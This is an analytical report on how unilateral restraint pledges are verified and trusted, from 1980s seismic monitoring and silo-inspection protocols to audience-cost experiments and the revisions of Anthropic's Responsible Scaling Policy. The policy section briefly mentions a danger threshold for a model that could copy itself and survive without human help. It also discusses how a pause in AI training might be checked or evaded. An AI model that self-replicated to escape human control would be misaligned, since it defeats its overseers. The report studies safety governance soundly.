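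The teams began with instruments on the surface. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) predicted that later instruments, in boreholes about 90 metres deep, would detect explosions on the test site equivalent to a few tons of TNT, thousands of times smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. But the teams installed these only in early 1987, as the moratorium was ending, so the most sensitive instruments were running for little or none of it.

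Three stations around one site also could not cover a whole country. On 1 August 1986, there was a tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic, where earthquakes are uncommon. Data from nearby stations could not show whether it was a secret test, but data from distant ones showed that it was an earthquake, according to Smith in *Geosciences*. A 1986 study that Cochran cites estimated that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if the tester muffled the explosion in a large cavern. One of the three people who wrote the study led the NRDC project's seismic research.

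When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the scientists switch off the stations around each test. Restarting them took so long that they were off about half the time. Cochran thought the project could still meet its scientific aims if the delays became shorter, because the stations were meant to detect secret tests rather than record announced ones. NRDC also learned from each shutdown that a test was coming. But a host that can shut off the stations can also do so to hide something, even if outsiders then know when to be suspicious.

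The stations were also useful in a dispute about the size of Soviet tests, which the Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited to 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size, or yield, from the magnitude of its seismic waves:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

Analysts use explosions of known size to set A and B, the constants in the formula that converts seismic magnitude to yield. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under Kazakhstan does, so the same explosion looks larger in Kazakhstan. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, where the rock also carries waves well, appeared to be 300 kilotons under the Nevada formula. The US government then corrected Soviet readings by only about half as much as the seismic data suggested, and repeatedly accused Moscow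 of likely violations. The new stations in Kazakhstan could measure how much strength waves lost between the two sites by recording Nevada tests. Preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

Stations inside the country can also detect several kinds of wave. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor of K, combining them gives an accuracy of K^(1/√Z). With one method accurate to within a factor of two, the estimate for a 150-kiloton explosion could fall anywhere between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining three such methods narrows the factor to about 1.5 and the range to between 100 and 225 kilotons.

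In Washington the project influenced Congress more than the president. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year, but Congress dropped the measure before it became law. NRDC gave its project some of the credit for the vote, though it had an obvious interest in doing so. The Reagan administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada unless they first watched an American explosion. In 1987 the White House rejected a plan for 12 more stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no data from there. A more lasting change came in April 1988, when American and Soviet scientific bodies agreed to build a joint network with stations in both countries.

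Van der Vink and Paine conclude that verification was never the main obstacle, because the administration wanted to keep testing. Paine worked for NRDC, but they also quote a former Pentagon official who had opposed a ban and who wrote in 1988 that some officials preferred a rival measuring technique because it was useless for monitoring a complete ban. The stations thus weakened a technical objection without changing the administration's policy of continued testing.

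### A protocol the pledger can run alone

Demonstrative verification requires only the pledging government's permission, whereas the seismologists needed permission from two governments. According to UNIDIR's summary of Patton and Podvig's report, the pledger must publish a detailed protocol and rely on open data rather than intelligence estimates, and it may bring in independent observers. Publishing the protocol in advance makes it harder for the pledger to show only what suits it. Open data, such as commercial satellite images, lets anyone repeat the analysis, including governments that would not trust American or Russian intelligence. Observers can add confidence, but the method does not require a rival to send any.

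Patton and Podvig work through the case of a state that has 300 missile silos and promises to load no more than 100. It would proceed as follows:

1. The state publishes the locations of all 300 silos and privately lists 200 empty ones.
2. It adds a long random number to each entry on the private list, then runs each entry through a hash function, a calculation that turns text into a code from which nobody can practically recover the text. It publishes the 200 codes. If it later changed an entry, the code would no longer match.
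3. Every six months, on the day before a demonstration, a public source of random numbers picks two of the 200 entries. One such source is a University of Chile service that uses earthquake readings and data from Santiago's public transport.
4. The state reveals those two entries, and anyone can check them against the published codes. The random number also decides which of the two silos it will open.
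5. The state opens that silo on a livestream. A live radio programme in the background shows that the video is not a recording, and satellites can later photograph a pattern painted beside the silo to confirm the location.

Suppose the state keeps 150 missiles loaded but lists 50 of those silos as empty. Each demonstration then has a 25% chance of selecting a loaded silo, and four demonstrations over two years have a 68% chance of selecting at least one. Under the earlier condition for keeping a pledge, a 25% chance of detection means that the pledger's loss from exposure must be at least four times its gain from cheating. The test is much weaker against small violations, since with five extra missiles each demonstration has only a 2.5% chance of selecting a loaded silo.

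The state could instead unload 50 missiles before each demonstration and reload them afterwards. That would take 100 operations every six months, which Patton and Podvig think satellites or other monitoring would probably detect. It would be easier to list 50 of the 150 truly empty silos twice. Every silo the state opened would then be empty, and the two revealed entries would name the same silo only about once in 400 demonstrations. Patton and Podvig propose drawing two entries to deter this, but concede that the chance of finding a duplicate is small. The state could rule out duplicates by publishing one code for each of the 300 silos, but random draws would then sometimes reveal which silos held missiles.

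A day's notice may also be too long, because Patton and Podvig estimate that removing a missile's warheads takes at least several hours and removing the missile several more. A deep silo may be hard to see into by satellite, but leaving its cover open for days would itself be evidence that the silo is empty, because missiles and warheads need a controlled environment.

A simpler method has been proposed for warheads in storage. The state would put barriers with metal reflectors in front of its bunkers, and radar satellites would look for signs that someone had moved the barriers. In a crisis, this could show that the state was not preparing those weapons for use, but not whether it kept others elsewhere.

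Satellites, hash functions and public random numbers already work, but the complete procedures are still proposals, and Patton and Podvig outline experiments to test them. In March 2023 inspectors practised confirming the absence of nuclear weapons at a former Swiss air-defence site, according to *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2025). But that exercise tested an on-site inspection, which requires a partner that a unilateral pledger may not have.

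### What the 9M729 display could not show

On 23 January 2019, ten days before Russia announced its moratorium on intermediate-range missiles, its defence ministry showed equipment for the disputed 9M729 missile at a park near Moscow. The ministry invited foreign military attachés and called the event one of its "transparency measures", according to Interfax's *Russian Defense Ministry to present Iskander-M 9M729 missile at briefing*. TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers* cited an unnamed source who said that American officials had stayed away.

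Visitors saw a launcher and a launch canister, but not the missile outside its canister, according to The Diplomat's *Russia Holds Briefing on Alleged INF Treaty-Busting Missile* (2019). The dispute was about the missile's range, which depends on such things as fuel, engine and weight. The canister was about 7.9 metres long, only about 15 centimetres shorter than a Soviet missile cancelled because it would have broken the INF Treaty, according to The War Zone's *Russia Shows Off Parts of Its Controversial Cruise Missile System*. The canister's size therefore neither proved nor refuted the American accusation.

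Opening the canister would not have settled the matter, since Russia had chosen the exhibit and could have kept different missiles in the field. Choosing the missile at random would have met that objection, but visitors would still have needed to examine its insides or have reliable flight-test data. Russia also had military reasons not to give foreign officers that information.

### How proof can endanger the pledger

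Coe and Vaynman believe this problem is the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, one state might arm and the other wants to be sure it has not. Monitoring must be good enough to make secret cheating unattractive, but reveal so little else that the monitoring state is not tempted to attack or build up its own forces. Suppose monitoring has to catch cheating 60% of the time. If inspectors could reach 80% before learning anything dangerous, any level between 60% and 80% would work. If they would learn too much at 40%, no level would work. The model implies that without this trade-off, the two states could always find a workable deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

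A pledger's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating, because the pledger may have other reasons to keep them out. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That access could also have endangered Saddam, because the same office protected him, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it still had something to hide.

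How much monitoring exposes depends on what else is at the site and how narrowly the monitor can look. For the INF Treaty, American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. A trusted third party could also limit exposure by reporting only whether the pledger had complied, though rivals might doubt its impartiality.

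A country that makes a unilateral pledge gets no access in return for what it reveals, but it can design the demonstration to limit what an attacker learns. Suppose 100 of its 300 silos are loaded and an attacker would aim two warheads at each silo that might hold a missile. The attacker would need 600 warheads if it could not tell which silos were loaded, but only 200 if it knew all the empty ones. Patton and Podvig say that their protocol would disclose 20 empty silos in ten years. Because the protocol discloses two each time, the total could reach 40, but the attacker would still need 520 warheads. Moving missiles between silos would make this information less useful.

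The trade-off doesn't explain every refusal. In 1987 the White House rejected more seismic stations, even though the Soviet Union was ready to accept them and they would have revealed few other secrets.

### Ranking pledges by how visible they are

Coe and Vaynman argue that a capability is harder to monitor if it is small, quick to produce, spread over many sites, or similar to something civilian. The table lists pledges from easiest to hardest to check by these criteria, though the order is partly a matter of judgement.

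| Pledge | What outsiders can see without permission | What they may miss | What the pledger could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| No destructive anti-satellite tests | The launch and the debris | The weapon, and tests that avoid a hit | Notice of launches |
| No nuclear tests | Seismic waves from most explosions | Very small or muffled explosions | Seismic stations near test sites |
| No deployment of certain missiles | Silos, bases and flight tests | Hidden mobile launchers and exact range | Random openings of silos |
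| Warheads kept in storage | Known bunkers and activity around them | Contents, and weapons elsewhere | Barriers that satellites can monitor |
| A pause in AI training | Large data centres and their power supply | What the chips are computing | Records and resident evaluators |
| No biological weapons | Large plants and some accidents | Small laboratories and the purpose of research | Visits and published research |
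| Limits on autonomy software | Vehicles and exercises | Who or what decides to fire | Demonstrations of the controls |
| No first use of nuclear weapons | Doctrine, readiness and exercises | A leader's future decision | Warheads stored away from missiles |

Without agreed inspections, a pause in AI training is easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons only because the largest training runs need buildings that are hard to hide. A no-first-use pledge is the hardest to verify because only a war would test it.

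### Checking a pause in AI training

Outside analysts can already estimate how much electricity a large data centre could use from satellite images of its cooling equipment and substations, and planning records often add details. But the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Suppose a site draws 500 megawatts, of which 300 go to training. If the owner paused training and left those chips idle, demand would fall to about 200 megawatts. If it used them to serve customers instead, demand would hardly change. A fall would not prove compliance either, because the owner could be training on rented chips elsewhere.

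A meter inside the site might reveal more, because thousands of chips training one model often work in step, making their power demand rise and fall together. But batteries can smooth out this pattern, and the developer would have to let someone install the meter. Without it, electricity data is more useful for checking a promise not to build larger data centres than a promise not to train in existing ones.

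Chip accounting means tracking how many advanced chips a developer has and where they are. It can be used to estimate the shortest time in which the developer could break its pledge. Suppose a pledge rules out any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second. A developer with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the limit, while one with 100,000 would need about 29. Sales records and site visits can support the count, but resale, smuggling and rental can make it less reliable. Better training methods would also let the developer train a more capable model without exceeding the limit.

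Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. One proposed remedy is to build chips that keep tamper-resistant records of their work. Another, based on the hashing method for silos, is for a developer to publish codes for its training records as it goes along, then let an outside laboratory repeat randomly chosen parts of the work. This could show that the records were genuine. Showing that they were complete would also require the developer to account for every chip's time, and outsiders would need to trust the chip count. Neither method is yet an established way to verify a pause. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. With AI, even letting inspectors into the building would not reveal which use was under way.

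Outside groups already test models that developers give them, which can show what a particular model can do but not whether the company is training another. Some developers have promised to admit evaluators to work inside the company. If these evaluators could choose what to examine, they could look for undisclosed models by comparing training records with power bills and chip inventory, and by asking staff about projects missing from the records. They would also see trade secrets and security weaknesses, so a company would want to limit what they could report. If they could report nothing without its approval, outsiders would learn little from their presence. A right to announce that they had lost access would give outsiders at least the kind of warning that NRDC received when the Soviet Union switched off the group's seismometers.

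## Experiments and statistical studies of pledges

When a rival cannot inspect, it may hope that the pledger's own public will punish a broken promise. Political scientists have tested whether the public does so mainly through survey experiments. Each respondent reads one randomly chosen version of an invented crisis and then rates how the leader handled it, so any difference in average ratings between versions comes from the wording or from chance. The invented leaders usually threaten to fight and much less often promise to hold back.

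### Leaders who back down

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, gave American adults a story in which one country invades its neighbour. In some versions the president stays out from the start, and in others he threatens to intervene and then does nothing. The invaded country gets no help in either case, so the difference in approval measures how much support the president loses by making an empty threat. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), which built on Tomz's design, reports that difference as 16 percentage points. Tomz also varied the attacker's government, motives and strength, and found that empty threats reduced approval under a wide range of conditions. The loss was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down. When Tomz asked for reasons, 72% of respondents said they disapproved because the president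 had said one thing and done another.

Comparing a president who backs down from a threat with one who stayed out mixes two complaints, that the first president broke his word and that he made a threat at all. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call the public's dislike of the threat itself a "belligerence cost" and designed an experiment to separate it from the cost of inconsistency. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about consistency. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) also objects that earlier survey stories failed to separate different reasons for disapproval. One is doubt about competence, since a president who backs down may look as if he misjudged the crisis from the start.

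A pledge of restraint contains no threat, so any part of Tomz's 16 points that reflects dislike of belligerence cannot be used to predict how the public would treat a broken pledge.

### A leader who promises to stay out and goes in

Levy and colleagues directly tested the effect of breaking a promise of restraint. Between June and August 2014, they recruited 2,226 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and divided them into six groups. Everyone read about an invasion that continued after the president had made his position public.

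| What the president said | What he then did | Explanation given | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | None | 51% |
| The US would stay out | Sent forces | None | 41% |
| The US would stay out | Sent forces | New information | 51% |
| The US would send forces | Sent forces | None | 53% |
| The US would send forces | Stayed out | None | 29% |
| The US would send forces | Stayed out | New information | 65% |

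Levy and colleagues isolate the effect of inconsistency by comparing presidents who ended up doing the same thing. Approval was 22 points lower for a president who stayed out after threatening to fight than for one who had always said he would stay out. It was 12 points lower for a president who fought after promising to stay out than for one who had threatened to fight. People therefore punished both kinds of inconsistency, but they punished the empty threat more.

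The same table shows how much approval a president loses by abandoning a promise of restraint, which matters to a rival deciding whether to trust a pledge. Approval was 51% if he kept his word and 41% if he broke it. If he broke it but explained the change by new information, approval was 51%, the same as if he had kept his word.

In the explanation, respondents read that new information suggested involvement was in American interests and that military experts agreed. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested these two parts separately and found that each reduced the penalty, new intelligence slightly more than expert agreement. Governments that abandon pledges can nearly always offer a similar explanation, and the public cannot check intelligence that is secret. In terms of the earlier condition for keeping a pledge (d × A ≥ G), the audience cost A was modest even though every respondent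 learned of the breach, and a plausible excuse removed it.

It is unclear why the public was more forgiving of a broken promise to stay out. Among respondents who read no explanation, those whose president had gone in were 8 points more likely to assume that he had received new information. Levy and colleagues also suspect that people took the promise to mean staying out "at this time". If so, breaking a pledge with a fixed term or precise conditions might draw more public disapproval, but they left that for others to test.

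After either kind of reversal, the share of respondents who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American promises rose by more than 30 percentage points. The share who thought the president incompetent also rose by more than 30 points after an empty threat, but by only 8 after a broken promise to stay out. Voters apparently can see that a broken pledge makes their country harder to trust without thinking much worse of the leader who broke it.

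Respondents were younger and better educated than American adults overall. About 86% were under 44, compared with 44% of all adults, although the results were similar within subgroups. A bigger problem is that the invented breach, sending troops to help the victim of an invasion, may be popular for its own sake, whereas secretly resuming a banned weapons programme probably would not be. The scenario resembles an unreciprocated pledge in one way, because the president held back at first and the attacker carried on regardless. But his promise was about someone else's war, and he did not ask the attacker to match it. A company's customers might also react quite differently from voters.

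Even the 12-point penalty may not be stable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint not yet peer reviewed when it appeared, repeats the experiment with respondents from July and August 2021. They again punished a president who backed down from a threat, but did not lower their support for one who intervened after promising to stay out. American opinion about foreign wars could well have shifted in the seven years between the experiments. Based on these two results, a leader who breaks a promise of restraint should expect a small penalty at home and possibly none.

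### Which signals people believe

Quek tested his four types of costly signal on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. In the scenario, Country X threatens to go to war unless Country Z withdraws from a disputed territory. Respondents learned that the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly, then rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

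| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk: already paid | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands: paid only if X backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment: paid over time whatever X does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible: paid now, recovered if X follows through | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four types of cost, a small cost made the threat no more believable than no cost. Quek thinks this supports Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve, because a determined actor would have paid more. Only reducible costs helped even when they were small. Installment costs had the weakest effect, and the difference between a cost of 10 and a cost of 0 was small enough to be chance. If these results apply to pledges of restraint, a deposit that the pledger forfeits by cheating would be more believable than a promise to pay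 for foreign observers every year.

The column for costless threats is a reason to be careful with that ranking. A threat that costs nothing is the same under all four headings, yet its score ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so respondents were evidently reacting to the phrasing as well as the cost. Reducible costs also started from the lowest score, which left them the most room to improve. At a cost of 2, they still scored below a costless threat in the tied-hands wording.

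Quek had earlier run signalling games for real money, online and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Players he had assigned high resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, as theory predicts. But receivers backed down just as often without the costly signal as with it. About half of those who received a costless threat backed down.

Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, surveyed a representative sample of the American public and found a negativity bias, with people taking another state's aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but doubting its conciliatory ones. If officials share this bias, a pledge of restraint may have to overcome more doubt than the threats in Quek's experiments did.

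### Whether the public would reciprocate

People can believe a rival without wanting to match its restraint. In April and May 2021, researchers described to about 4,600 American adults a future contest in the Arctic in which a Russian president announces that he is closing some of his bases there. Respondents then said whether the United States should close some too. The researchers varied how many bases he closed and whether he had a reputation for favouring force or diplomacy.

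When the United States began with nine bases to Russia's seven, and Russia closed one, about 30% of respondents supported an American cut if the Russian leader was a hawk and about 46% if he was a dove. When Russia began with nine bases to America's seven and closed one, only 17% to 20% supported an American cut, whether the leader was a hawk or a dove. Respondents were still 31 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace than that the hawk did, but they didn't think his sincerity made it wise to keep fewer bases than Russia.

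Support for reciprocating from the weaker position rose sharply when Russia closed seven of its nine bases, but still only to 44%. The closures also left the United States ahead locally, which is a problem for GRIT because its steps must never impair the initiator's ability to defend itself. The respondents were ordinary Americans, and real officials would know more about the bases and the leader closing them. But the result fits the archival cases, in which a rival's own military needs predicted its response better than the pledger's apparent sincerity did.

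### The objection from history

Historians and historically minded political scientists doubt that audience costs matter much outside surveys. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for the mechanism in crises since 1945 and found "hardly any" evidence of it. They argue that leaders avoid unambiguous commitments because they consider them imprudent, and that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches earlier statements. Voters also worry about national honour whether or not anyone has made an explicit threat. Authoritarian opponents may not see the domestic pressure to follow through that a democratic leader has supposedly created for himself.

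Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar verdict in 2012 after studying a dozen great power crises. He found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them, and he struggled to find a case where they played much of a role. In the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, President Kennedy announced his blockade on television, which should have made retreat politically very damaging for him. Yet Trachtenberg's evidence suggests that Khrushchev paid little attention to American domestic politics.

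Defenders of the theory reply that the effect is hard to see in the historical record. If leaders expect heavy punishment for backing down, they will avoid making threats they might have to abandon, and historians will rarely see a leader punished. An opponent that knows a threat would be binding may also concede before a crisis begins. On this view, a leader's reluctance to commit himself in public is evidence that he fears being punished for backing down. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test with crises, because both a punished leader and a cautious one would count as evidence for it.

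The same caution probably affects pledges. A leader who fears being held to a promise of restraint can attach conditions to it or leave its terms vague, as Russia did when it did not say whether a temporary American deployment would end its missile moratorium. Either approach reduces the audience cost of breaking the pledge later.

Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether people in a rival country expect a leader to lose support at home for failing to carry out a threat. In October 2025 they told 1,404 Americans about a foreign country in a dispute with the United States over a military base. Respondents who read that its leader had threatened to remove the base by force and then done nothing estimated his approval at home to be almost 29 points lower than respondents who read of no threat did. The expected loss was about the same for a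 dictator (30 points) as for an elected leader (27).

This answers part of the historical objection, and it weakens the assumption that audience costs help only democracies. Earlier experiments in China and Russia also suggest that citizens there disapprove of leaders who back down. But Takei and colleagues asked respondents how the foreign public would react. An official like Khrushchev would have had to think of the question himself during a crisis, then give the answer some weight against everything else he knew. The experiment shows that people can work out another country's audience costs when prompted, but leaders may still seldom do so on their own.

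### GRIT in the laboratory

Psychologists began testing Osgood's strategy in the 1960s with repeated games based on the prisoner's dilemma. Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick published one of the best-known tests in 1968. Players held "missiles" that they could convert into "factories" over a series of moves. Players did well if both converted, but a player who kept missiles while the other disarmed did better still. Some participants unknowingly faced a programmed opponent that was slightly more cooperative than they had just been, and in some versions it honestly announced its moves in advance. Others faced an opponent that matched them.

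Both programmed strategies produced more cooperation than two ordinary players usually managed. This gives some support to the idea that one side can improve a relationship by its own conduct. The support for GRIT in particular is weaker, because plain matching also worked, and a player that only matches never has to hold back alone for long.

Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues ran a longer series of experiments in the 1970s and 1980s. Their programmed partner stated an intention to reduce conflict, announced cooperative moves in advance, and then made them. Both individuals and small groups cooperated more with this partner than with one that merely copied their last move. People who had started out competitively also responded to it. These results support Osgood's rule that the initiator should announce each step, since the copying partner could be just as cooperative but gave no warning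 of its moves.

The games leave out most of what makes unilateral restraint dangerous. After every round, each player sees exactly what the other did, so verification is perfect and immediate. A player who trusts the wrong partner loses a few points or a little money and can recover in the next round, whereas a state may lose a war. No legislature, general or ally can object to a move. The programmed partner is also sincere, so participants are always right to trust it.

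These experiments are also limited by their use of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players gain more from joint cooperation than from joint conflict. Evangelista's documents suggest that in 1955 the United States preferred both sides continuing to arm to both disarming. A player with those preferences would have no reason to respond to honest announcements, however many there were, and the experiments included no such player.

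### Reciprocity among three great powers

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman used collections of events, drawn largely from newspapers, to follow relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China over roughly four decades of the Cold War. Coders had scored each event by how friendly or hostile it was. Goldstein and Freeman combined the scores into a time series of each country's behaviour towards each of the others, then estimated how much a country's conduct depended on its own recent behaviour and how much on what the others had just done.

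A simplified version with invented weights shows what such a model can reveal:

A's cooperation next month = 0.7 × A's cooperation this month + 0.1 × B's cooperation this month

The first weight represents habit and the second reciprocity. Suppose B makes a single gesture worth 10 units. A responds with 1 unit the following month, and the effect then fades to 0.7, 0.5 and so on. If B repeats the gesture every month, A's response builds to about 2.2 units after three months and 3.3 after a year, even though A is no more inclined to reciprocate than before. (The example ignores any reaction by B to A's response.)

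Goldstein and Freeman found both habit and reciprocity in the behaviour of the three powers, and relations between two of them sometimes affected the third. They concluded that a cooperative initiative is more likely to succeed if its maker sustains it long enough to overcome the other side's inertia. This agrees with Osgood's advice to persist when a rival does not respond, and it offers one reason why a brief pledge might fail even with a rival that tends to reciprocate.

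The statistical studies use evidence from actual governments with actual weapons, unlike the surveys and games, but researchers could not assign pledges at random. Two countries may become friendlier at the same time because of a common threat or a change of leadership, and one may respond to a gesture it expects before the other makes it. Many friendly acts were also part of negotiated exchanges. Cooperation scores put speeches, trade deals and troop withdrawals on a single scale, so the estimates cannot separate the effect of an unverified promise from the effect of keeping it.

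## The record of AI developers' safety pledges

AI developers have been publishing safety pledges since 2023 and revising them for almost as long, so outsiders can compare a company's early promises with its later ones. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. It adopted the first version without waiting for any competitor to accept the same terms.

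### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It put its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

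ASL-3 required stronger safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. It could release the model only after experts had tried and failed to get help causing a catastrophe from it. If Anthropic's ability to build models outpaced its safeguards, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

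The policy also laid out how a pause would work. Anthropic would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts both computing power and better training methods. The tests were set to trigger before a model reached the danger level. If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff checked whether the test had been too cautious. If the test had not been too cautious, training would resume only once the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and senior executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

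Competitors' conduct had little influence on Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic would measure the danger of its models against a world without other companies' advanced AI, so a rival's reckless release could not make its own model count as safe. According to a footnote, this was to avoid a "race to the bottom". The main exception was an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state's reckless AI development made a global catastrophe imminent and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only after consulting governments, and it would explain the decision publicly as far as possible. A commercial rival with weaker safeguards would not normally have counted as such an emergency.

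Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, said the company was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies and start a "race to the top". This resembles the reasoning behind GRIT.

Anthropic would run the tests, interpret the results and decide whether the safeguards were good enough, and nobody outside the company could order a pause. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management.

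### How the pledge came to depend on competitors

In October 2024, the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but broadened the exception for competitors. Under that exception, as worded in a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add only a little to the risk. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

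A footnote in Anthropic's safety policy now allowed the company to justify a dangerous model of its own by pointing to another company's, which it had ruled out a year earlier. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, concludes that the footnote made all the commitments conditional in principle. Few readers seem to have noticed this effect.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, centres on a distinction between what the company will do regardless of competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

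| Version | If safeguards are not ready | What competitors' conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release | Almost nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Use equivalent interim measures, or else restrict the model and pause training | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
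| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general duty to pause | Anthropic will delay if it is clearly ahead, or to match competitors that all have strong safeguards |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic removed the general duty to pause and the escalating safety levels for future models. It turned protection against theft by states, which the old policy would have required for some more advanced models, into a recommendation to the industry. The company kept the ASL-3 protections already in place and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It also kept a channel for staff to report violations anonymously and a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its procedures.

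To compensate, Anthropic introduced two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company calls ambitious but achievable, though "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make its own contribution to the danger small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. In that case, Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

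### What Anthropic would still pause for

An appendix to version 3.0 lists three situations in which competitors' conduct creates a commitment. Two involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic initially defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
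- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
- It has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

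None of these commitments requires pausing in a close race against a careless competitor. An unreciprocated pledge would be most demanding in such a race, which Anthropic considered likely enough to prepare for.

The appendix also puts the burden of proof on the case for restraint. Under the 2024 exception, Anthropic's safeguards stayed in place unless it decided that a rival's conduct justified lowering them, whereas under version 3.0, uncertainty about rivals usually means it has no duty to delay. Suppose four competitors are close to building highly capable models and all four are careful. If Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each, it has only a 41% chance of obtaining the evidence it needs about all four. The company acknowledges that in many cases it will not have enough information. It hopes that developers will make their safety efforts easier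 for others to see, which would help, but they have the same reasons for secrecy as anyone else who makes a safety pledge.

Later versions made smaller changes. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. The current wording, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that it would "strongly consider" pausing. This gives some indication of the company's intentions, but Anthropic could consider a pause, reject it and still comply.

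The definition of a highly capable model has also changed, and with it the trigger for the commitments to delay. Since July, one test has been whether AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automated research. If automation greatly accelerated the work but other factors held the overall pace steady, that test would not be met. Anthropic's explanation is that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which has been hard to define. The change may well be sensible, but it lets AI do a large part of the research before the commitments apply. (A model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost would also count.)

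Other revisions strengthened outside scrutiny. In April Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In July it promised to disclose every redaction in the public version, but it also narrowed access to the unredacted report from all regular staff to at least 200 employees.

### The argument that the least careful developer would set the pace

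Anthropic defends version 3.0 by arguing that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company said this situation had not yet arisen.

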